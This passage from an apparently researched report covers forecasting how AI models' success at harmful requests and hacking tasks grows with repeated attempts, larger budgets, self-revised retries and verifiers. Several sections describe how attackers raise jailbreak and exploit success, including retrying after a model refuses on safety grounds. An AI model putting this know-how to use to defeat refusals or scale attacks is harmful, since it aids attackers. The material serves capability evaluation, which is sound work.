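$$\binom{n}{s}\frac{B(s+\alpha,\;n-s+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$
where B is the beta function, a standard integral. Multiplying these probabilities over all the tasks gives a score for the pair, and a computer searches for the pair with the highest score.
4. Average $1-(1-p)^k$ over the fitted distribution, for any k.

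In step 3, a task with no successes counts as evidence that p is low, but p need not be zero. Near zero, the Beta density has the form in Schaeffer's theorem, with α in place of b, so α is the exponent of the power law.

The average in step 4 works out as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all j earlier attempts at that task failed. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation. The first attempt fails with probability 4/4.4, or 91%. The second fails with probability 5/5.4, or 93%, because a task whose first attempt failed is more likely to be hard. By the hundredth attempt, the chance of another failure is 99.6%. The next table compares these tasks with a benchmark that has the same pass@1 but equally difficult tasks.

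| Attempts | Success rates follow the Beta distribution | Every task has the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | Practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | Practically 100% |

In Feng's simulation of 159 tasks, estimates of α and β from 50 attempts per task were almost as good as estimates from 1,000. But the simulated success rates followed a Beta distribution, so the simulation tests only the fitting, not whether success rates on real tasks follow that distribution.

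Feng and colleagues also tested their method, SABER, on real data. The version that worked best starts from the measured pass@n and uses the fitted distribution only for α:

$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-(1-\text{pass@}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the example above, 26% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts. Ten times as many attempts multiply that by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.4, which leaves between 10% and 11%. A smaller α means slower growth. Starting from the same 74% at 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes more than 6,000 attempts if α is 0.4 and about 800 if it is 0.8. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

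The real data came from 159 harmful requests and twelve combinations of attack method, target model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The plug-in method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula, had an average error of 12.0 points because it treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, when many succeed by the thousandth. SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations. Its largest error was a forecast of 82.5% where the true rate was 88.6%.

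Kazdan and colleagues add a way to spend the attempts more efficiently. At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, so it is a waste to spend attempts finding out whether an easy task has a success rate of 25% or 75%. Their procedure always gives the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. They support this with a calculation for a simpler estimator. If the evaluator somehow knew every p in advance, the best number of attempts at a task would be proportional to

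$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)^{2k-1}}$$

which is largest when p is 1/(2k). For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, the tasks most worth sampling are therefore those that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the whole method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, checking each forecast against 10,000 real attempts per item. Its forecasts were more accurate than those from a straight line or from an earlier method of Schaeffer's, which sorted the tasks' success rates into bins before fitting a curve and consistently forecast too little success at large k. They say they couldn't easily tell from the real data how much of the gain came from the choice of tasks. In simulations, that choice helped most when a benchmark had many easy tasks and a few very hard ones.

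### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A developer may also want to know what will happen when people send a model millions of different requests, most of them only once. The danger then comes mainly from the requests with the highest p. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of requests to try to predict the highest p in a much larger set.

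The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century. The researchers measure the probability p that the model will produce the harmful output for each request in the sample, convert it into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. In many kinds of data, the score exceeded by one request in n rises by the same amount each time n is multiplied by ten, so they fit a straight line to those ten points and extend it to larger n.

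Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. The method predicts that one in 10,000 will have a p of at least 0.56%, and one in 100,000 at least 2.1%. An evaluator who sent 1,000 requests and sampled one answer to each would probably see no harmful output, but could still predict that a much larger set would include requests that succeed about once in 50 attempts.

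Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. They mostly measured p directly from the probabilities that a model assigned to one particular harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help detect a problem in advance but too imprecise to calculate how many attempts an attacker would need. With a forecast of 1%, for example, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, so the attacker might need anywhere from ten to a thousand attempts per success.

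Across a wider range of sample sizes, including some of only 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the requests did so 72% of the time. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for any useful instructions. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

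Low probabilities also add up across requests. If 500,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. It is the equivalent of pass@k for attempts that are all worded differently.

Two later papers build on this approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to reliably forecast the worst results in the other 70%. But the set contained 25 paraphrases of each request, so a random split probably put versions of the same request on both sides, which makes forecasting easier. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast.

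### Where forecasts fail

A forecast beyond the tested number of attempts always depends partly on assumptions. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, work out how much. From $n$ attempts at each task, an evaluator can learn the benchmark averages of $p$, $p^2$, and so on up to $p^n$. But pass@k depends on the averages up to $p^k$, so when $k$ is greater than $n$, the averages above $p^n$ are missing. Adding more tasks makes the known averages more precise but doesn't supply the missing ones. In the simplest case, with one attempt per task, an evaluator could test a million tasks from each of the two benchmarks with a pass@1 of 10% and see the same 10% success rate on both.

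If 26% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts, pass@1000 could be anywhere from 74% to almost 100%. It would be 74% if all the unsolved tasks are impossible, and almost 100% if every task is equally difficult. The Beta forecast of 89% falls between these values because of the shape the evaluator assumed. Using the full set of success counts usually narrows the range, but sometimes only slightly.

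Singh and Singh measured the range on Brown's data, using four combinations of model and benchmark. They asked what an evaluator with 16 attempts per task could conclude about the failure rate at 1,000 attempts, even with unlimited tasks of the same kind. The highest possible failure rate was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts per task, the range for the mathematics problems in MATH shrank to about 3%, which shows that a moderate increase in attempts per task can make a forecast far more reliable. The uncertainty usually comes from tasks with p between 1/k and 1/n, which the model rarely solves in testing but often solves by the kth attempt.

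The Beta distribution can be badly wrong when one task is much harder than the rest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem in more than 20% of attempts. A smooth curve fitted to the easy problems gives almost no probability to one this hard. Singh and Singh found that the Beta forecast understated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. The error in pass@k was only about 0.2 percentage points, because the hard problem was one of 127. But if it had been the one dangerous task in a hacking benchmark, the forecast would have implied near-certain success when an attacker still had a 27% chance of failing after 1,000 attempts.

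**Tasks with p exactly zero.** Under a Beta distribution, every task has some chance of being solved, so the forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. On CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at each of 87 of the 140 problems. If all 87 are impossible for it, pass@k can never exceed 38%. But 10,000 failures on a problem don't rule out a p of up to 0.03%. An evaluator can add a fixed share of impossible tasks to the Beta distribution, but the data will provide little evidence of how large that share should be.

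In principle, a model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing will eventually produce any answer. In practice, p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, can be so small that nobody will ever see a success, and sometimes it is zero. Brown and colleagues found one GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never got right in 10,000 attempts, and the answer key turned out to be wrong. In a hacking test, the token budget may be too small for any successful attack, or the agent may lack a tool it needs. These zeros result from how the test is set up, and an attacker with a larger budget or better tools would not face them.

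**A different mix of tasks.** The fitted α and β describe one model on one set of tasks with one set of tools. A second benchmark with an α of 0.2 and a β of 2 would also have a pass@1 of 9%, but its pass@1000 would be 72% instead of 89%. An evaluator who fitted the curve on the first benchmark and applied it to targets like those in the second would overestimate pass@1000 by 17 points. Feng and colleagues found that SABER's average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.9 points when they fitted it to 40 requests instead of 159, but the 40 came from the same set. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble the sample, and warn that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Neither study shows how well a forecast fitted on old hacking competitions would hold for a company's network.

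Like pass@k, these forecasts don't account for learning from earlier failures. In the Beta example, after 100 failed attempts at a task, the next attempt has only a 0.4% chance of success. An attacker who works out what went wrong may do much better than forecast.

Even without learning from failures, an attacker can raise the success rate by varying the attempts. Wang and colleagues had models write down observations about a programming problem, combine them into many different plans and then turn each plan into code. With 200 attempts per problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 55.6% of their hardest benchmark by ordinary sampling and 77.0% when the attempts were based on different plans. Each planned attempt used about six times as much text, so part of the gain came from extra computing. But planning still solved more problems when both methods used the same number of tokens, once that number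 passed about 10,000 per problem.

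## What more attempts gain on hazardous tasks

Forecasts of pass@k assume that the attacker repeats the evaluator's test unchanged, with the same model, tools and token budget and a fresh start each time. Besides making more attempts, real attackers can let each attempt run longer or use what went wrong in one attempt to improve the next. They can also train the model further or redesign the software around it first. If any of these works better than plain repetition, pass@k understates what the attacker could achieve with the same compute.

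### One budget, several ways to spend it

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, compared these options on hacking tasks. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model that anyone can download and modify, in an existing agent program for capture-the-flag tasks, and removed the tool that let the agent give up.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. InterCode CTF has 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. The researchers dropped 10 that nobody could solve, for example because a server had gone offline, and divided the rest into 54 for development and 36 for testing. NYU CTF has 200 test tasks from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions.

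An agent issues a command and reads the result in each round. Wei and colleagues made 12 attempts at each task, estimated pass@k for k from 1 to 10, and varied the maximum number of rounds from 10 to 30. More attempts and more rounds both raised the success rate substantially, with diminishing returns. The agent often wasted extra rounds by repeating the same command in a loop. A new attempt may avoid the loop, which is one reason to restart a run that has stopped making progress.

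In a further experiment, the agent could learn from its failures. After each failed attempt, the same model read a record of it and revised the instructions for the next one, without help from people or a stronger model. The agent solved more of the InterCode test tasks this way than with the same number of independent attempts. Pass@k is therefore not an upper bound on what an attacker can do with k attempts.

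To compare the options fairly, Wei and colleagues gave each one the same compute, equal to 8 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The number of attempts this allowed at each test task varied widely.

| Use of the 8 GPU-hours | Attempts at each task |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts of up to 20 rounds | 33 |
| Independent attempts of up to 50 rounds | 5 |
| Revising the instructions after each failure | 15 |
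| Training the model or redesigning the agent first | 3 |

The agent skipped tasks it had already solved, so later passes through the benchmark used less compute than the first. Revising the instructions gave the largest gain, even though it allowed fewer than half as many attempts as plain repetition.

The best option improved on the baseline pass@1 of 58% by more than 40%. If that is a relative increase, as the paper's wording suggests, the agent solved at least 81% of the tasks. Part of the gain comes from counting many attempts instead of one. If every task had been equally difficult, two attempts would have been enough to raise 58% to 82%. Comparing revised attempts with independent ones is more informative, since in both cases a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

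That comparison used only one model, which is now old, and 36 fairly easy tasks, so each task changes the score by almost 3 percentage points. The published error bars cover chance variation between attempts but not the choice of tasks. The experiment shows that learning from failure can beat repetition, but the advantage may be much larger or smaller for a current model on a harder target.

Some attackers get only one try, because a failed attempt changes the target or alerts its owner. Wei and colleagues measured pass@1 for these cases. Allowing more rounds helped up to 40 rounds but not beyond, and took about 2.5 GPU-hours. Training the model on its own successes took 7.1 GPU-hours, including the tests. The researchers also had the model propose new designs for the agent and kept the one that did best on the development tasks. This found better designs, but the scores were noisy and each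 proposal took about 2 GPU-hours to test. An attacker with only 8 GPU-hours can't do much of this preparation, although a design or a trained model can be reused on later targets.

### Does training widen what a model can solve?

Training can raise pass@1 while barely changing pass@k at larger k, as Milletarì and Kundu found on business tasks. It can even lower pass@k. Wei and colleagues collected 33 successful attempts on the development tasks and trained the model to imitate them. After five passes through this data, the model did better than the original on the test tasks at every k they measured. After ten passes, its pass@1 on the development tasks was higher, but its pass@k at larger k was lower on both sets of tasks because its attempts had become too similar to one another.

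Researchers have studied the same trade-off much more thoroughly in mathematics, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful outputs more likely. Developers use it to build reasoning models, so its effect on pass@k matters to any evaluator who compares successive versions of a model.

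Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. On a hard competition set, one trained model started nearly 30% ahead but still fell behind at large k.

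A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. The original models also assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve.

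*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) agrees and offers a mechanism. RLVR can only work with solutions that the model happens to produce. On an easy problem, most attempts take a good approach, and training reinforces it. On a hard problem, a small batch of attempts may contain no good approach, and training can then commit the model to a bad one. The model's pass@1 rises because of the easy problems, while its pass@k at large k falls because of the hard ones.

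Other replies dispute that training has to work this way. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 attempts succeeded. Some unsolvable problems became solvable, but others became unsolvable, which hid the gain. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the original model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems that the model often solved already could lower pass@256.

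*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Because the guidance comes from outside the model, these gains are compatible with what Yue's group found about distillation. The overtraining paper is better evidence that reinforcement learning alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

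The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements on single steps multiply over a long solution. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete the task about once in eight attempts. Training added nothing new, since the model could already do every step, but before training it failed too often to be useful to an attacker.

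This matters for hacking because a network attack can take dozens of steps. Training that barely helps an attacker who can retry short tasks many times could still make long attacks feasible. An evaluator can't tell from a rise in pass@1 whether this has happened. Measuring pass@k at a large k, before and after training, would help.

### Longer attempts

AISI and Irregular studied the length of attempts on their own private hacking tasks. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can't process that much text at once, so the agent software condensed earlier parts of the attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allow.

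Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a little over 5 points for each doubling. At that rate, gaining about 5 more points takes another 2 million tokens per attempt at the start of this range and another 50 million at the end.

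AISI and Irregular note that they studied only hacking and could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software around them. They add that their samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, so more data could shift the curves.

AISI later repeated the exercise on public benchmarks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes 80%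 of the time. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because a few months earlier AISI had put the longest task in its suite at 12 hours.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A small budget limits the best models most, so evaluators who use one will underestimate both the newest model's capabilities and how fast models are improving.

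More attempts can't always make up for a small token budget per attempt. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task rose roughly in line with the time the task would take a person. An hour-long task needed millions of tokens. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network until it had at least 30 million tokens. Thirty attempts of 1 million tokens each would have used the same compute and, on this evidence, would all have failed. This minimum may fall as models become more efficient, but any given model's success rate per attempt is practically zero below some budget.

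AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes one case that shows how a token cap can lead evaluators to underestimate a model. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest hacking tasks, but not on the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt.

### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed amount of compute, an attacker has to choose between many short attempts and a few long ones. Let F(x) be the chance that an attempt of length x succeeds at a given task. A total budget B pays for B/x independent attempts, so the chance of at least one success is

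$$1-\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr)^{B/x}$$

When F(x) is small, this is largest at the length x that maximizes F(x)/x, the chance of success per token. Suppose that a single attempt has a 1% chance of success with 2 million tokens, 12% with 10 million and 30% with 50 million. A total of 50 million tokens would then allow any of the following.

| Division of 50 million tokens | Chance of at least one success |
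|---|---|
| 25 attempts of 2 million | 22% |
| 5 attempts of 10 million | 47% |
| 1 attempt of 50 million | 30% |

In this invented example, the shortest attempts usually end before the model has made progress, while the longest one uses many tokens on a run that went wrong early. AISI and Irregular saw the same pattern on their difficult tasks, where the average amount spent per success fell and then rose as the budget per attempt grew. The best length will differ from task to task, and an attacker who doesn't know it in advance may waste some of the budget finding it.

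METR's RE-Bench (2024), an earlier example, compared agents with human experts on engineering tasks from AI research, which OpenAI's framework also treats as a dangerous capability. METR (2026), a review of ways to measure ability, cites it for a pattern that still holds on most tasks, where agents do better than people when little money or time is available and people do better when there is more. The agents' scores rise quickly and then level off. Once a run has levelled off, the remaining budget is usually better spent on a new one, and METR considers keeping the best of several runs a legitimate way to find out what an agent can do.

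METR has since turned the crossing point into a measure called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents (METR, 2026). METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, some models reached horizons of a few thousand dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort in the contest. METR tested only models that were already behind the frontier.

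The strongest hacking models now level off much later. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave two Anthropic models up to six hours to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and then almost none. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, with no clear plateau. An attacker would therefore do better to restart Opus 4.6 often, but would lose a lot by stopping every Mythos Preview attempt after 30 minutes.

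Evaluators often estimate the effect of a smaller budget by checking whether a long attempt had already succeeded by an earlier point. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this for Cybench and found that success rose with both tokens and money per attempt. The method requires no new attempts, but METR warns that an agent may plan differently for a week of work than for a day. A model told it had only 2 million tokens might take a quicker route, so the method could underestimate what short attempts can do.

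The boundary between one attempt and many is also becoming less clear. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model could submit up to 999 answers within a single run, improving its last answer or trying something quite different each time. A pass@1 result under these rules already includes a lot of retrying, so it can't be compared with a pass@1 from a test that allows one submission.

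### Repeated attempts at writing exploits

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner would not allow. Two benchmarks from May 2026 test whether models can write exploits for real software, but neither includes many attempts per task.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each, and the reported score is the best of the three. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44%. On those 18, it succeeded in a median of two out of three attempts. This implies a pass@1 of between 24% and 36%, clearly below the 44% reported for three attempts.

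None of the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested gained full control under the standard setup. GPT-5.5 did so once, when it ran inside OpenAI's own agent program. Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would have helped, because the failed attempts stalled at many different points instead of running out of turns. That is a reasonable argument about longer attempts, but a much weaker one about more attempts. Three failures on a flaw are compatible with a per-attempt success rate as high as 63%. A model's 123 failures across all the flaws would lower that limit to about 2.4%, but only if every flaw were equally difficult, which is very unlikely.

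They also tried coaching the models during an attempt with standard messages, such as ones telling a model to submit what it had or to carry on when it stopped early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate stage of the attack on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16. Mythos Preview gained full control on 16 instead of 18, a difference that could easily be chance with three attempts per flaw. The coaching messages contained no analysis of what had gone wrong, so these results don't contradict the gains that Wei's group found.

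*ExploitGym* is larger, with 898 tasks based on flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system. In the main test, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard security defences switched off. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Wang, Schiller and colleagues say that more attempts might raise these figures, and their data support this. The two models solved 91 of the same tasks, so an attacker who ran each model once would have solved 186. All the models together solved 239 tasks when the six-hour runs are included.

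Running two models is a form of repeated sampling with more variety, and it helped in *ExploitGym* for the same reason that varied plans helped in programming. That result doesn't show how much one model would gain from a second attempt. Neither does the increase to 239, because it combines the effects of longer attempts and additional ones.

Some failures in *ExploitGym* look fixable by a retry. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had judged the flaw unusable, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks for safety reasons. In either case, an attacker would start again. Other failures may persist however many attempts are made, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

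Wang, Schiller and colleagues also re-ran the solved tasks with standard defences switched on. Mythos Preview solved 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved before, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. Defences clearly help, but these figures probably overstate the effect. A model that solves a task in two out of three attempts will fail a third of the time on a rerun, even if the target hasn't changed. To separate the effect of the defences from chance, the evaluators would also have to repeat the attempts without defences.

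### From tests to real attacks, and beyond hacking

The tests differ from real attacks in ways that could make their results too low or too high. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a real intrusion campaign in which people chose the targets, checked the model's output and made the main decisions. The model sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. A person who can spot such an error and redirect the work learns from failure much better than a model that revises its own instructions. None of the experiments above measures how much this human help adds.

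Irregular found in late 2025 that models did far better on self-contained puzzles than in open-ended environments. Average success on its hardest private puzzles rose from near zero to roughly 60% within months, but in larger environments the models still lost track of what they had done and failed to change course. That gap has since narrowed. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending that network, so these success rates don't transfer directly to a network with an active security team.

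Almost all of this evidence comes from hacking. AISI says more testing is needed to learn whether its results extend to other fields. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

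How easily an agent can check its work also matters within security. *Beyond Success Rate* included a defensive test in which agents investigate records of a past attack. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models, and more expensive runs did not reliably do better. The extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the important clue. An agent searching old records gets no clear signal that it has gone wrong, as it would from an exploit that fails to run.

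HealthBench and the defensive test don't measure dangerous ability, so they are only indirect evidence about biological or chemical weapons. If AISI's explanation is right, though, a model that advises on laboratory work would gain less from longer attempts than a hacking agent, because it can't test a procedure by running it on a computer. Its user could still ask for a hundred procedures, but finding one that works might require a laboratory and weeks of skilled work.

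## Knowing which attempt succeeded

Pass@k counts a task as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt worked. But if a model writes fifty plans and only one would work, the attacker gains little unless they can identify it.

A verifier is whatever the attacker uses to check whether an attempt has worked. It can be a program that tests each result, an expert who reads it, another AI model that judges it, or a trial in the real world. Success with a verifier is the probability that an attacker who makes k attempts, and acts on one that the verifier accepts, gets a working result. It equals pass@k only if the verifier is perfect, meaning it accepts every attempt that worked and rejects all others.

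### When the verifier makes mistakes

Let t be the true acceptance rate, the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt that worked, and let f be the false acceptance rate, the chance that it accepts an attempt that failed. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt after another and acts on the first one that the verifier accepts. Each attempt works and gains acceptance with probability pt, or fails and gains acceptance anyway with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the attacker tries again. Rejections only delay the result, so the chance that the first accepted attempt is genuine is

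$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Take a task with p = 2% and a verifier with t = 90% and f = 5%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 work, and the verifier accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 that failed. Only 18 of the 67 accepted attempts work, so the attacker's chance of success cannot exceed 27%, however many attempts they make. Pass@50 for the same task is 64%.

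If the attacker has to stop after k attempts, the verifier may not have accepted anything by then. Writing s for the chance that it accepts any given attempt, pt + (1 − p)f, the probability of success is

$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds for someone who makes all k attempts and then picks one of the accepted results at random. The next table compares this with pass@k and with an attacker who can try every accepted result until one works.

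| Attempts | Pass@k | Acts on the first accepted result | Tries out every accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 27% | 84% |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | 27% | Practically 100% |

If an attacker can test every result the verifier accepts, the verifier's mistakes slow them down but don't limit their chance of eventually succeeding. They need about 56 attempts per success instead of 50, because the verifier rejects some results that would have worked, and they have to test 3.7 accepted results per success on average. This hardly matters if a test means running a program on their own computer, but if it takes a month of laboratory work, they may only manage a few. With plenty of attempts, the chance of success is 27% with one test, 61% with three, and 96% with ten.

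Pass@1 and pass@k are the two extremes of this formula. If t equals f, the verifier accepts good and bad results equally often, and the formula reduces to p. An attacker who can't tell good results from bad ones gains nothing from extra attempts, so pass@1 is the right measure. If f is zero, the verifier accepts only genuine results. A low t slows the attacker down, but with enough attempts they succeed as surely as pass@k implies.

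Whether a verifier is good enough depends on how f compares with p. In the example, the cap would rise from 27% to 95% if f fell from 5% to 0.1%. The original verifier, with f = 5%, would also give a cap of 95% on a task that the model solves half of the time, but less than 2% on a task that it solves once in a thousand attempts. An attacker therefore needs the most accurate verifier on the tasks that take the most attempts to solve.

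### Experiments with imperfect verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for such a cap in real models. They used HumanEval, the programming problems that OpenAI wrote to test Codex, and MBPP, another set of simple programming problems. Other researchers had added many tests to both sets. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to decide whether a program was really correct. From each model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

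Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than the share of problems that GPT-4o solved in one attempt, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. Most of the wrong programs came from a minority of problems with poor tests. If the original tests had served as both the verifier and the answer key, all of these programs would have counted as successes, hiding the limit on what more attempts could achieve.

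In a further experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and a wrong program that passed the original tests a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. If no program passed within the allowed number of attempts, the score was zero. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

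More attempts can make results worse because problems vary in difficulty. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. This happened much faster for some models than for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The penalty depends on how much a false success harms the attacker. Someone who tries a broken exploit on their own copy of a program loses a few seconds, so their penalty is close to zero and extra attempts can't hurt them. If a broken exploit would reveal a long-planned operation, the penalty could be far above 8.

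Iyengar turned the formula for success with a verifier into a method for dividing a fixed budget between attempts, models and verification. The method uses a pilot, a small set of attempts at tasks whose right answers are already known, to estimate how p, t and f vary between tasks. It then predicts the success of each possible plan. On public data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

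One of these benchmarks, on software repair, shows why no fixed rule works everywhere. With a single attempt, discarding repairs that an AI judge scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded repairs were correct and there were no other attempts to use instead. With more attempts, a strict judge became worthwhile. To find out how strict the judge should be, an attacker would need to run a pilot, which would require some way to tell which attempts had really worked.

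The formula also improves forecasts. When a simulated verifier sometimes accepted wrong answers, a power law fitted to 32 attempts per task kept predicting growth and was off by an average of 7.6 points over the range up to 8,192 attempts, compared with 1.9 points for Iyengar's method. With real tests on competitive programming problems, the advantage of Iyengar's method shrank to 0.6 points, and the power law was slightly better at forecasting pass@k itself. An accurate forecast of pass@k can therefore be a poor forecast of what someone with an imperfect verifier would achieve.

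The false acceptance rate also varies between models. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of GPT-4o's. This is compatible with Stroebl's finding that weaker models do worse, because Stroebl's group measured how many accepted programs were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured how many wrong programs the tests accepted. GPT-4o's wrong programs pass the tests more often, but it writes far fewer of them. An evaluator who measures f for one model can't assume it will be the same for a stronger successor.

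### Choosing without a verifier

An attacker without a verifier can still use majority voting, which means making many attempts and taking the most common answer. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. On a question with two possible answers, for example, the model must be right more than half the time. Otherwise, extra attempts make the attacker more likely to choose a wrong answer.

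| Votes | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

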